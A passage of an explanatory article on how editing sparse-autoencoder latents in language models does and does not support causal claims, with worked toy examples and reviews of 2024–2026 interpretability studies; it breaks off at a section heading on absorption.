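# Causal claims from editing a few latent features of a language model

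## What it means to edit a latent and claim a cause

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The text passes through a stack of layers. For every token position, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which later layers compute on. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's outputs by what these activations contain and how later layers use that information.

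Researchers often explain a language model's output by editing its activations. They find a few components that seem to represent a concept, change them while the model runs, and observe that the output changes. This shows that changing those components can affect the output. The researchers then conclude that the model uses the concept to produce its output, which may well be true but is a broader claim than the experiment establishes.

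### Neurons and latents

The obvious components to study are a model's neurons, the units inside a layer that each output one number. For years, most of the field thought neurons were nearly impossible to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a direction, or a pattern across many neurons. Because these directions overlap slightly, a single neuron would carry parts of several unrelated concepts.

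A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent (many papers call it a "feature"). A latent has an activation, which measures how strongly it is present in a given input, and a decoder direction, the vector it contributes when it is active. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes the activation $z_j$ of latent $j$ from the model's activation $h$, and the decoder builds an approximation $\hat{h}$:

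$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot h + b_j^{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = b^{dec} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the latent's encoder weight vector, $d_j$ is its decoder direction, the $b$ terms are learned constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \lVert d_j\rVert_2\right]$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes most $z_j$ to zero on any one token. It includes the length of $d_j$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

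The reconstruction is never perfect. Whatever it misses is the error term $e$, so that

$$h = \hat{h} + e$$

holds exactly, by definition, for any SAE however poor. In the Claude 3 Sonnet work the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which can leave a good deal in $e$.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that different sparse decompositions can score about equally well on the training objective, which contains nothing about human concepts. A low loss therefore does not make a dictionary the right one. A dictionary can split one concept among several latents, or leave a general latent inactive where a more specific one carries the general concept.

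Neurons now seem easier to interpret than the case for SAEs assumed. Cammarata estimates, from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. These findings weaken the reason for training an SAE, but they do little to solve the problem of causal claims, because editing a neuron raises the same questions as editing a latent.

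### Four ways to edit, with numbers

A toy case with two dimensions is enough to show what each edit does. Let latent 1 have direction $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and latent 2 direction $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with no decoder bias. On some input latent 1 has activation 2, latent 2 has activation 1, and the error term is $e = (0.1, -0.2)$. The model's activation is then

$$h = 2d_1 + 1d_2 + e = (2.7,\ 0.6)$$

Suppose the output is the first coordinate minus the second. Without an edit, it is 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1. The table shows the standard edits to latent 1, where $h'$ is the edited activation.

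| Edit | Formula | Toy case | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, to zero | $h' = h - z_j d_j$ | from 2 to 0 | 0.1 |
| Ablation, to the mean | $h' = h + (\bar{z}_j - z_j)\, d_j$ | from 2 to a mean of 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Clamping | $h' = h + (c - z_j)\, d_j$ | from 2 to c = 10 | 10.1 |
| Steering | $h' = h + \alpha d_j$ | α = 3 | 5.1 |
| Patching | $h' = h + (z_j^{source} - z_j)\, d_j$ | from 2 to 1.2, the value on another input | 1.3 |

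Ablation, clamping and patching all replace the latent's value with a chosen one, and differ in where that value comes from. Steering adds a fixed amount to the latent, whatever its current value. The choice of value matters for ablation because zero is arbitrary for many model components, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. For a sparse latent, zero is at least a common value.

Patching, also called an interchange intervention, can replace a whole activation or just one latent's share of it. It gives researchers control over what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablation disturbs any information an activation carries, including that the text is English, that it states a fact, and that it concerns this landmark. Patching in the activation from "The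 Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. As a result, the experiment can only find components that differ between the two prompts.

Every formula in the table starts from $h$ and so keeps the error term. Another way to ablate latent 1 is to replace $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out latent 1. This also drops $e$, so the activation becomes $1d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the output is −0.2. Compared with the original output of 2.1, the ablation now appears to have an effect of 2.3, rather than the 2.0 found when the error term was kept. The extra 0.3 is the error term's contribution to the output, 0.1 − (−0.2), and is unrelated to latent 1. When Templeton and colleagues clamp a latent, they leave the error term in place for every input and at every token position.

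A researcher who drops the error can still make a fair comparison by measuring the ablated reconstruction against the full reconstruction, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does. In the toy case, the full reconstruction gives 1.8 and the ablated one gives −0.2, so the drop is again 2.0. The two procedures agree here because the output is linear. If the output could not fall below zero, the error-preserving ablation would still lower it from 2.1 to 0.1, a drop of 2.0, but the reconstruction would go from 1.8 to 0, a drop of 1.8. Real networks are nonlinear almost everywhere, so the two procedures can produce different effect sizes for the same latent.

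Setting a latent to zero also differs from removing its direction. After the error-preserving ablation, the activation is (0.7, 0.6), which still has a component of 0.7 along $d_1$. Latent 2 supplies 0.6 of that component because the two directions overlap, and the error term supplies the other 0.1. Projecting out $d_1$ would give (0, 0.6) and an output of −0.6. Writing a value along $d_j$ also doesn't guarantee that the encoder will return that value when it is run again on $h'$. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) had to make the write about 3.5 times larger for one latent before the encoder returned the activation they wanted. "We set the latent to 5" can therefore describe several different changes to the model.

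### From the edit to the cause

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe how researchers usually choose which latents to edit. The researchers run the model on many prompts, score each latent by how its activation varies with the behaviour they are studying, and keep the few that score highest. The score might be a correlation, or the difference between the latent's mean activation on prompts with and without the behaviour. They normally label a latent by reading the texts on which it activates most strongly. They then ablate or steer the chosen latents, measure an outcome such as the probability of an answer or the share of replies that refuse, and name the labelled concept as the cause.

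Templeton and colleagues give a strong example of this reasoning in their work on a latent for errors in code. The latent fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on typos in English prose. They noted that this showed only what the latent responds to, and that a latent could respond reliably to something "and then have no function". So they tested its effect by clamping it. Clamping it to a high value on correct code made the model output an error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted what the code would have printed without the bug.

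They considered steering results like these compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the latents. The argument is strong because the labels came from texts where the latents were active, the edits were made where they were inactive, and the effects still matched. But they also found that interesting results typically required values outside the range observed on the SAE's training data. For example, setting the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. An effect at such values shows how the rest of the network responds to an unusual activation, but not how it responds to ordinary ones.

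### Four kinds of claim

"This latent causes the behaviour" can mean at least four things, and the nine cases that follow are judged against them. An *effect claim* is that this edit changes this output. A *concept claim* is that the output changes because the labelled concept changed. A *natural-mechanism claim* is that the model uses the latent this way on ordinary, unedited inputs. A *completeness claim* is that the edited latents account for all or most of the behaviour.

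Suppose a customer-service model apologises in 80% of its replies to complaints and 5% of its replies to neutral messages. One latent, labelled "user frustration", has an activation of about 3 on complaints and 0 elsewhere. When researchers clamp it at 30 on neutral messages, the apology rate rises from 5% to 90%.

That result, together with a control in which a random direction of the same length does nothing, is enough to support the effect claim. The claim applies to that edit, on those prompts, with that way of counting apologies.

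This result doesn't establish that the latent represents frustration. The latent might represent the register of customer-service emails, or just raise the probability of the word "sorry". To support the claim about frustration, the researchers need to test other behaviour that frustration should change. They could ask the edited model how the customer feels, or try politely worded complaints that contain none of the usual angry words. If the edited model describes the customer as content but still apologises, the claim that the latent represents frustration fails, though the claim about the edit's effect on apologies still stands.

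Suppose the label passes every such test. A value of 30 is still ten times what complaints produce, so the researchers set the latent to 3 on neutral messages, and apologies rise from 5% to 6%. When they set it to 0 on complaints, apologies fall from 80% to 79%. The model has a latent for frustration, and setting it to 30 causes apologies, but the model's ordinary apologies seem to have another cause. The natural-mechanism claim needs evidence from values the latent normally takes, which clamping it at 30 can't provide.

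Che and Li found something very like this in a real model. Ferrando and colleagues had published, in 2025, a latent that fires on the names of entities about which Google's Gemma 2 2B answers questions wrongly. Steering with it makes the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities. Che and Li reproduced the steering effect and then swapped natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Write $r_K$ and $r_U$ for the model's rates of declining on known-entity and unknown-entity questions without any edit, $r_{K \leftarrow U}$ for its rate on known-entity questions when the latent takes its value from the matched unknown-entity question, and $r_{U \leftarrow K}$ for the reverse swap. Their two measures are then

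$$\text{installation} = \frac{r_{K \leftarrow U} - r_K}{r_U - r_K}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{r_U - r_{U \leftarrow K}}{r_U - r_K}$$

The denominator is the natural difference in declining between the two kinds of question. An installation value of 1 means that the latent's natural value alone reproduces the whole difference. The swap reproduced only a small fraction of it, and declining rose only when the latent was pushed beyond its natural range. The test could detect an effect, since a separately fitted refusal direction had one at natural values. So did a set of 147 latents for subject–verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70M, when the values were written in along the decoder directions.

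A claim of completeness needs still more evidence. Suppose that in the invented example, setting the latent to 0 on complaints instead lowered apologies from 80% to 50%. The model would then be using the latent, but removing it would account for only 30 points of the 75-point natural difference, or 40%. Other latents, other layers or the error term produce the rest, or can compensate for the latent once it is removed. Researchers can test a completeness claim by editing everything outside the named set and checking that the behaviour remains. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this test for confirming a circuit, the set of components supposed to perform a task.

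The four claims are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest. A model can use a latent on ordinary inputs, and the latent can account for nearly all of a behaviour, even if its label is wrong. Still, evidence for one claim does not establish the next. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal. If changing an activation produces more refusals, that shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it is *the* refusal mechanism.

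Overstatement of this kind seems common, though the counts are rough. Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute much of this to loose verbs such as "encodes" and do not treat it as a sign that the findings are unreliable. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for dedicated statements of the assumptions behind causal claims and found none in ten papers they had picked for the purpose. Human coders found none in a further 30 papers, but they worked from titles and abstracts, where such a statement would seldom appear. The list of missing assumptions is more useful than the count. For patching, it includes the assumptions that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways and that the patch does not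 activate a dormant one. For SAEs, it includes the assumptions that the dictionary matches the model's own units and that each latent represents one concept.

### Necessary and sufficient

Edits also differ in direction. Copying a latent's value from an input that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the latent is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour. Copying in the other direction, or ablating the latent where the behaviour occurs, tests whether it is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to explain why neither result implies the other. If component C is active when A *or* B is active, switching on A alone produces the behaviour, but switching off A alone does not remove it while B is still active. If C needs both A *and* B, switching off either one removes the behaviour, but switching on only one does not produce it.

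Language models contain many "or" arrangements, in which some components do little until another one fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a component that adds 10 points to an answer's score would appear to add only 3 when ablated.

Patching and ablation can disagree even when no backups switch on. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that the effect of a patch depends on how much a component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on how large the contribution is on the current input. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a score of −1, and the model answers "yes" when the score is above zero. Ablating one raises the score to −0.5, so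 the answer is still "no". On another input, each component contributes +1. Patching either of those contributions into the first run raises the score to +0.5, so either component is sufficient to change the answer to "yes", though neither is necessary for the original "no".

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that suppressing any one of three SAE latents left a model's performance on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three together at the same strength reduced its answers to placeholder text. Random directions that distorted the activation equally did not cause this damage. A researcher who ablated the latents one at a time would have judged all three unimportant.

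Researchers disagree about how much an ablation can establish, even when it breaks the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input (without this component, *this* output would have been different) and that average effects over many prompts cannot support it. Such a claim is unusually easy to check in a language model, since one can rerun the same prompt with the component ablated. But the objection still applies in another respect, because "without this component" has no single meaning. The researcher can set the component to zero, to its mean or to its value from another prompt, and the answer may depend on that choice.

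Removal can miss a latent that the model uses if the latent has a duplicate, so Che and Li add another test of use, called downstream rescue. They damage the model at an earlier point, restore the latent to its natural value while the damage stays in place, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. If several components carry the same information, removing one may do nothing, but restoring one should bring the behaviour back. They tried all three tests on directions that separate known from unknown entities, computed without an SAE as the difference between average activations. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, installation had a strong effect, while removal and rescue had weak ones. In Gemma, removal had the stronger effect, and installation and rescue were weak. Redundancy would explain the weak removal in Llama, but it also predicts a strong rescue, so redundancy alone can't explain the Llama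 results.

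## Latents ranked by activation and latents ranked by effect

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Google's Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. To find the SAE latents behind answers like this, Guo and colleagues used FDFI, a feature-importance method that scores latents from activations and outputs and allows for latents that rise and fall together. It selected 39 latents for naming a country's language. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", which rose to 0.353. Setting the 23rd to zero was an edit a quarter as large, but it raised the probability to 0.403, so on this prompt the 23rd latent had been making the right answer less likely.

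They picked this example after seeing their overall results. Their selection rule required that ranking latents by effect had already beaten FDFI, and only this case qualified. On two similar prompts, the 23rd latent mattered less. Ablating it raised "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629. The example illustrates how two rankings can disagree but gives no evidence of how often they do.

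The search for the "reasoning" latents and the "toxic persona" latent in later cases also started from contrasts in activation. But the effect of an edit depends on how the model's later layers respond when one latent changes and everything else stays the same.

### Why activations cannot settle the effect of an edit

Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates. One prompt gives the activation (1, 0) and the output 1, and another gives (2, 0) and the output 2. The function $F(x) = x_1 + t\,x_2$ fits both prompts for any value of $t$, because the second coordinate is 0 in both. Adding (0, 1) to the activation changes the output by $t$, which could be 100, −100 or 0. Every correlation, rank test and probe computed from the two prompts is the same for every value of $t$.

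Guo and colleagues prove the general version. If the average edit has any component outside the span of the differences between the activations that the prompts produce, data on activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. No statistic computed from such data can then determine the effect, unless the researcher can assume something further about how the output depends on the activation.

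Real edits fall outside the span because an edit moves only one direction, while natural prompts change a latent together with much else. In the evaluation, Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which span at most ten directions in a space of hundreds or thousands. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside those directions. Larger groups would span more, and Guo and colleagues make no claim about the span of all possible prompts.

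The researcher also has the model, however, and can calculate its response directly. Guo and colleagues define the *intervention attribution* of an edit as its first-order effect. If $H$ is the activation, $F(H)$ the output and $\Delta(H)$ the change that the edit makes, then

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast the output changes with each number in the activation. One backward pass, a calculation also used in training neural networks, produces the whole gradient for a prompt. A researcher can then estimate the effect of editing each latent without running the edits one by one, which saves a lot of computation with the 131,072 latents in the Gemma-2-9B dictionary. For patches, this estimate is called attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023.

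A latent's attribution score depends on which edit it estimates. For ablation, the formula multiplies the gradient by the latent's activation, so an inactive latent scores zero. For steering, it multiplies the gradient by the fixed amount added, so a latent that never fires on these prompts can still score highly.

### Three ways a probe goes wrong

To compare the two kinds of evidence on one scale, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, a straight line that predicts the output from how far the activation points along a latent's decoder direction at the last token of the prompt. Multiplying its slope by the average change that an edit makes to this score gives the probe's prediction, $\rho(\Delta)$. They then prove an exact identity:

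$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \underbrace{v^\top(\beta - \gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar{u})^\top \gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta(H) - \bar{u})^\top(\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\right]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average edit, $\gamma$ is the average gradient, and $\beta$ is the slope of a least-squares fit of the output on the whole activation. The vector $v$ describes how the whole activation usually moves when the probe's score changes by as much as the edit changes it.

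The table gives one of their small examples for each term. The last column adds the average effect of actually making the edit, which is easy to calculate for functions this simple.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | two coordinates, always equal | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
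| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The *Stein residual* comes from curvature. The line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1, but the cubic has a gradient of 3 at both points.

The *omitted-variable term* is a problem of correlation without causation. The two coordinates always move together, so the probe predicts the output perfectly from the first. But only the second affects the output, and the edit does not change it. An SAE can cause the same problem when it spreads a concept across several latents that fire together.

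The *edit-gradient covariance* appears when an edit is largest on the inputs where the model is most sensitive. Ablation often has this property, because it removes a lot from a strongly active latent and nothing from an inactive one. In the example, the edit is zero where the gradient is zero and −2 where the gradient is 1, so averaging the edits and the gradients separately misses half of the attribution.

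In that last example, though, the probe gives the exact effect and the gradient is wrong by a factor of two. The identity measures how far a probe is from the attribution, which only approximates the effect of a real edit. We can tell whether the approximation is good enough only by running edits.

### Predictions against real edits

Guo and colleagues used four models, GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks covered facts (such as capitals and birthplaces), antonyms, last letters, patterns set up within the prompt, and simple arithmetic. They chose latents on 7,063 prompts and measured gradients and the effects of edits on 1,755 others. The outcome was the log-probability of the answer, and every edit kept the SAE's error term.

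For the latents that FDFI selected, the attribution of a steering edit was typically 3 to 5% of the probe's prediction. Noise in the probes does not explain this low ratio. Guo and colleagues simulated noisy probes whose true slopes equalled the attributions, and the typical ratio was between 7 and 23%, depending on the model. No simulated value was as low as the real one.

They also steered by small steps along 380 directions with large probe slopes. The attribution was closer than the probe to the measured effect every time. This test favored the attribution, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

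Ablation is a harder test because it removes all of a latent's natural activation. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the sign correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and probes in 17–35%. The probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because a prediction of zero counts as wrong, and a probe that reads only the last token predicts zero whenever the latent is off there. Guo and colleagues later tried probes that average over the whole prompt, which nearly eliminated these zero predictions. The new predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases, and were typically 3 to 18 times too large compared with it. Probes are therefore poor guides to these edits, but the 17–35% figure makes them look worse than they are.

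Gradients predicted the size of an ablation's effect less reliably than its sign. Within a task, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but only at 0.60 and 0.57 on the two Gemma models.

The size of the intended edit matters a lot when choosing latents. The next table shows how often each ranking's top latent was the one, of the latents FDFI had selected, with the strongest response per unit of steering. There were 28 combinations of model and task, and choosing at random would succeed in about 3 of them.

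| Ranking | One standard deviation | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The column headings give the steering strength, either in standard deviations of the latent's score across similar prompts or in multiples of its highest observed activation. At five times the highest activation, which is about as strongly as researchers often steer, ranking by gradient is barely better than chance.

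These comparisons used the same prompts for the gradients and the edits. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablated them together on others. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations, and larger effects than those chosen by the difference in mean activation in 24. They beat the sets chosen by FDFI in 23, but the confidence interval included zero, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets did better on average. Attribution's advantage over FDFI, which the Turkish example illustrates, is therefore unproven.

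Ranking by activation can still find useful latents, even if it orders them badly. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, kept the top 50 latents for a steering task and drew another 50 at random from those ranked just below. Some of the 32 mixtures they tried on Gemma-2-2B steered better than the top 100. Their method instead adds latents whose decoder directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. It raised success rates by less than two percentage points in 19 of 24 comparisons, so the standard ranking usually did almost as well.

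### Latents that respond and latents that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that mainly respond to words in the input from latents that mainly raise the probability of words in the output.

They start by multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which gives a list of the 20 tokens the latent should promote most. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked listed token. If it has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is the change in

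$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

from the unedited run to the edited one. One latent in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Moderate steering with it achieves nothing recognisable. Strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent in a late layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces fluent sentences about hair.

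In samples of 100 latents per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late layers, but few latents scored high on both. Discarding latents with low output scores roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in steered text. Part of this increase is expected, because the output score already measures whether a latent promotes those tokens.

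AxBench is a more independent test because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads well. Arad and colleagues found that filtering raised their score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another, gains of about 90% and 20%. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the benchmark's published SAE results, which were well below their own unfiltered runs. Simply prompting the model for the concept scored 1.07.

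Selecting latents by output score would also discard those that contribute to intermediate steps. Both scores were low in the middle layers, perhaps because latents there feed later computations without being tied to particular words. A latent can be essential to a behaviour without promoting any token that a reader would associate with that behaviour.

Similar results predate SAEs. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality* that earlier researchers erased from a model the information a probe had found. The probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much the model's performance suffered. Tiwari and colleagues study the harder case of a probe direction that does change behaviour, and ask whether the latents closest to it are the ones that produce the effect.

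Although latents with clear meanings are not always the effective ones, SAEs with clearer latents tend to be somewhat better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured utility with AxBench's steering score. The rank correlation between the two, Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.298, which means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering.

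They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. This raised steering scores on all three models. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when selecting by output score. The correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This result shows that a researcher who selects latents by effect can no longer rely on the SAE's interpretability score to predict how well steering will work. The score describes the SAE as a whole, so the selected latents may still have clear meanings. The selection rule depends only on whether the next-token distribution becomes sharper or flatter, not on what concept a latent represents.

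### Recovered latents that never fire

Researchers can also identify a latent by geometry. They start with a direction for a concept, look for the closest decoder direction, and count the concept as recovered if the match is good. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this practice in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Knowing the true features let Bal present each one alone and check whether its matched latent fired. If the latent never fired, Bal called the match causally inert.

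According to the abstract, "up to 77%" of the features in a deliberately poor SAE that pass the usual threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.90, are inert. The body of the paper does not support that figure. In the original run, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were inert, but only one of those 17 had passed the threshold.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure, and the results changed:

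| SAE | Original run | Deterministic rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 17 of 22 matches inert (77%) | 3 of 18 recovered features inert (17%) |
| Good | 2 of 22 matches inert (9%) | 2 of 22 recovered features inert (9%) |

On a Windows machine, the poor SAE gave 4 of 19. Only the 9% figure therefore still holds, although the paper repeats the 77% in its conclusion and practical advice. The poor SAE also recovered 18 features in the rerun, whereas very few had passed in the original run, so the poor SAE was hardly the same in both runs.

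The surviving cases arise because the toy network sometimes stores two features as opposite ends of one axis, and the SAE learns a single latent for that axis. Because activations cannot be negative, the latent fires for one feature and never for the other. The usual matching score ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts both features as recovered. A score that kept the sign would have excluded both inert matches in the good SAE.

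Ablating these latents has no effect, but when Bal pushed them in the negative direction, the missing feature appeared in the output, with an effect 143 to 310 times larger than the average change in other features. A researcher who ranked latents by the effect of steering would put them near the top for a feature on which they never fire. The researcher would be right that steering these latents produces the feature, but wrong to conclude that the model normally uses them to produce it. Checking whether a latent fires on the feature takes one pass through the encoder.

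Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. One of the matched latents was inert, but only seven concepts passed, which is too few to estimate a rate.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Ranking latents by effect avoids the mistake in the Turkish example, where a high-scoring latent had a negligible effect. If the effect also appears on new prompts, it supports the claim that the latent has that effect. Guo and colleagues claim only this much and leave open whether a latent is necessary, sufficient or the only mechanism.

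The ranking can favour latents that have little to do with the concept under study. For example, a latent that is active on nearly every token and helps the model write grammatical English could come top in all eleven tasks, because removing it would lower the probability of "Turkish", "Arabic", "Paris" and "42" alike. Guo and colleagues' comparisons would not rule this out, because the researchers measure the absolute change in the log-probability of the right answer, which general damage also changes. They also divide by the size of the edit, which removes the advantage of large edits but does not detect a small edit that breaks something general. A better measure would be the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "Turkish" and "Arabic", together with a check on unrelated tasks. AxBench gives some protection, since incoherent text scores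 badly.

A gradient can also miss important latents. Suppose an output rises with a latent's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the latent is at 3. The gradient there is zero, so the predicted effect of ablation is zero, but setting the latent to 0 removes the whole output. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes a second-order correction that partly accounts for how the gradient changes. It would still fail in this example, because the curve is flat around 3. Averaging gradients at several points between the original and edited activations would detect the effect, but it requires more backward passes.

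Adding up the separate attributions of latents that are edited together ignores how the latents interact. On the Italian prompt, Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten latents. The summed gradients predicted that both ablations would make "Italian" more likely, but both made it less likely. Ablating single latents on the same prompt had given results close to the predictions. To support a claim about a set of latents, a researcher therefore has to edit the whole set at the strength the claim is about. The researcher can use the gradient to choose which sets to test.

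## One concept spread over several latents: the first-letter task

Editing a set of latents together still assumes that the same set carries the concept on every input, which is often false for SAEs. A latent that activates for a concept on most inputs can fail to activate on others where the model uses the same concept, because a different latent carries it there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption*, using a task with a clear right answer, naming the first letter of a word.

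### The spelling task

Each prompt gives a few solved examples, such as "mirth has the first letter: M", and then an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Gemma-2-2B should answer "D". Chanin and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the word's token and trained a linear probe on them for each letter. The weights of the D probe give a direction for "starts with D" that doesn't depend on any SAE, so the researchers could use it to check what the SAE latents were missing.

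They then looked for the letters in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, using the dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, one or two latents had encoder directions clearly closer to the probe's than all the others. No SAE latent recognised letters as well as the probe did. In SAEs with a low $L_0$ (the average number of latents active per token), the letter latents were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. With a high $L_0$, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

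Feature splitting is a harmless explanation for some of the misses. In one dictionary for layer 0, latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues detected such cases with k-sparse probing, which fits a classifier that may use only $k$ latents. They raised $k$ one step at a time and counted an extra latent as part of the split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines how many of the classifier's detections are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A researcher who has found both halves of a split concept can edit both.

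The word "short" was harder to explain. In a dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe detects the S there and the model spells the word correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

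To find out which latents mattered on "short", Chanin and colleagues estimated how ablating each one would change

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_y$ is the model's logit (its raw score, before conversion into a probability) for the correct letter and the sum runs over the 25 wrong ones. They used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the original and edited activations. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. They then removed the component along the S probe from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, which had no significant effect. The model was using the letter in latent 1085, and the rest of the latent's content didn't matter for spelling.

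### Why sparsity training rewards absorption

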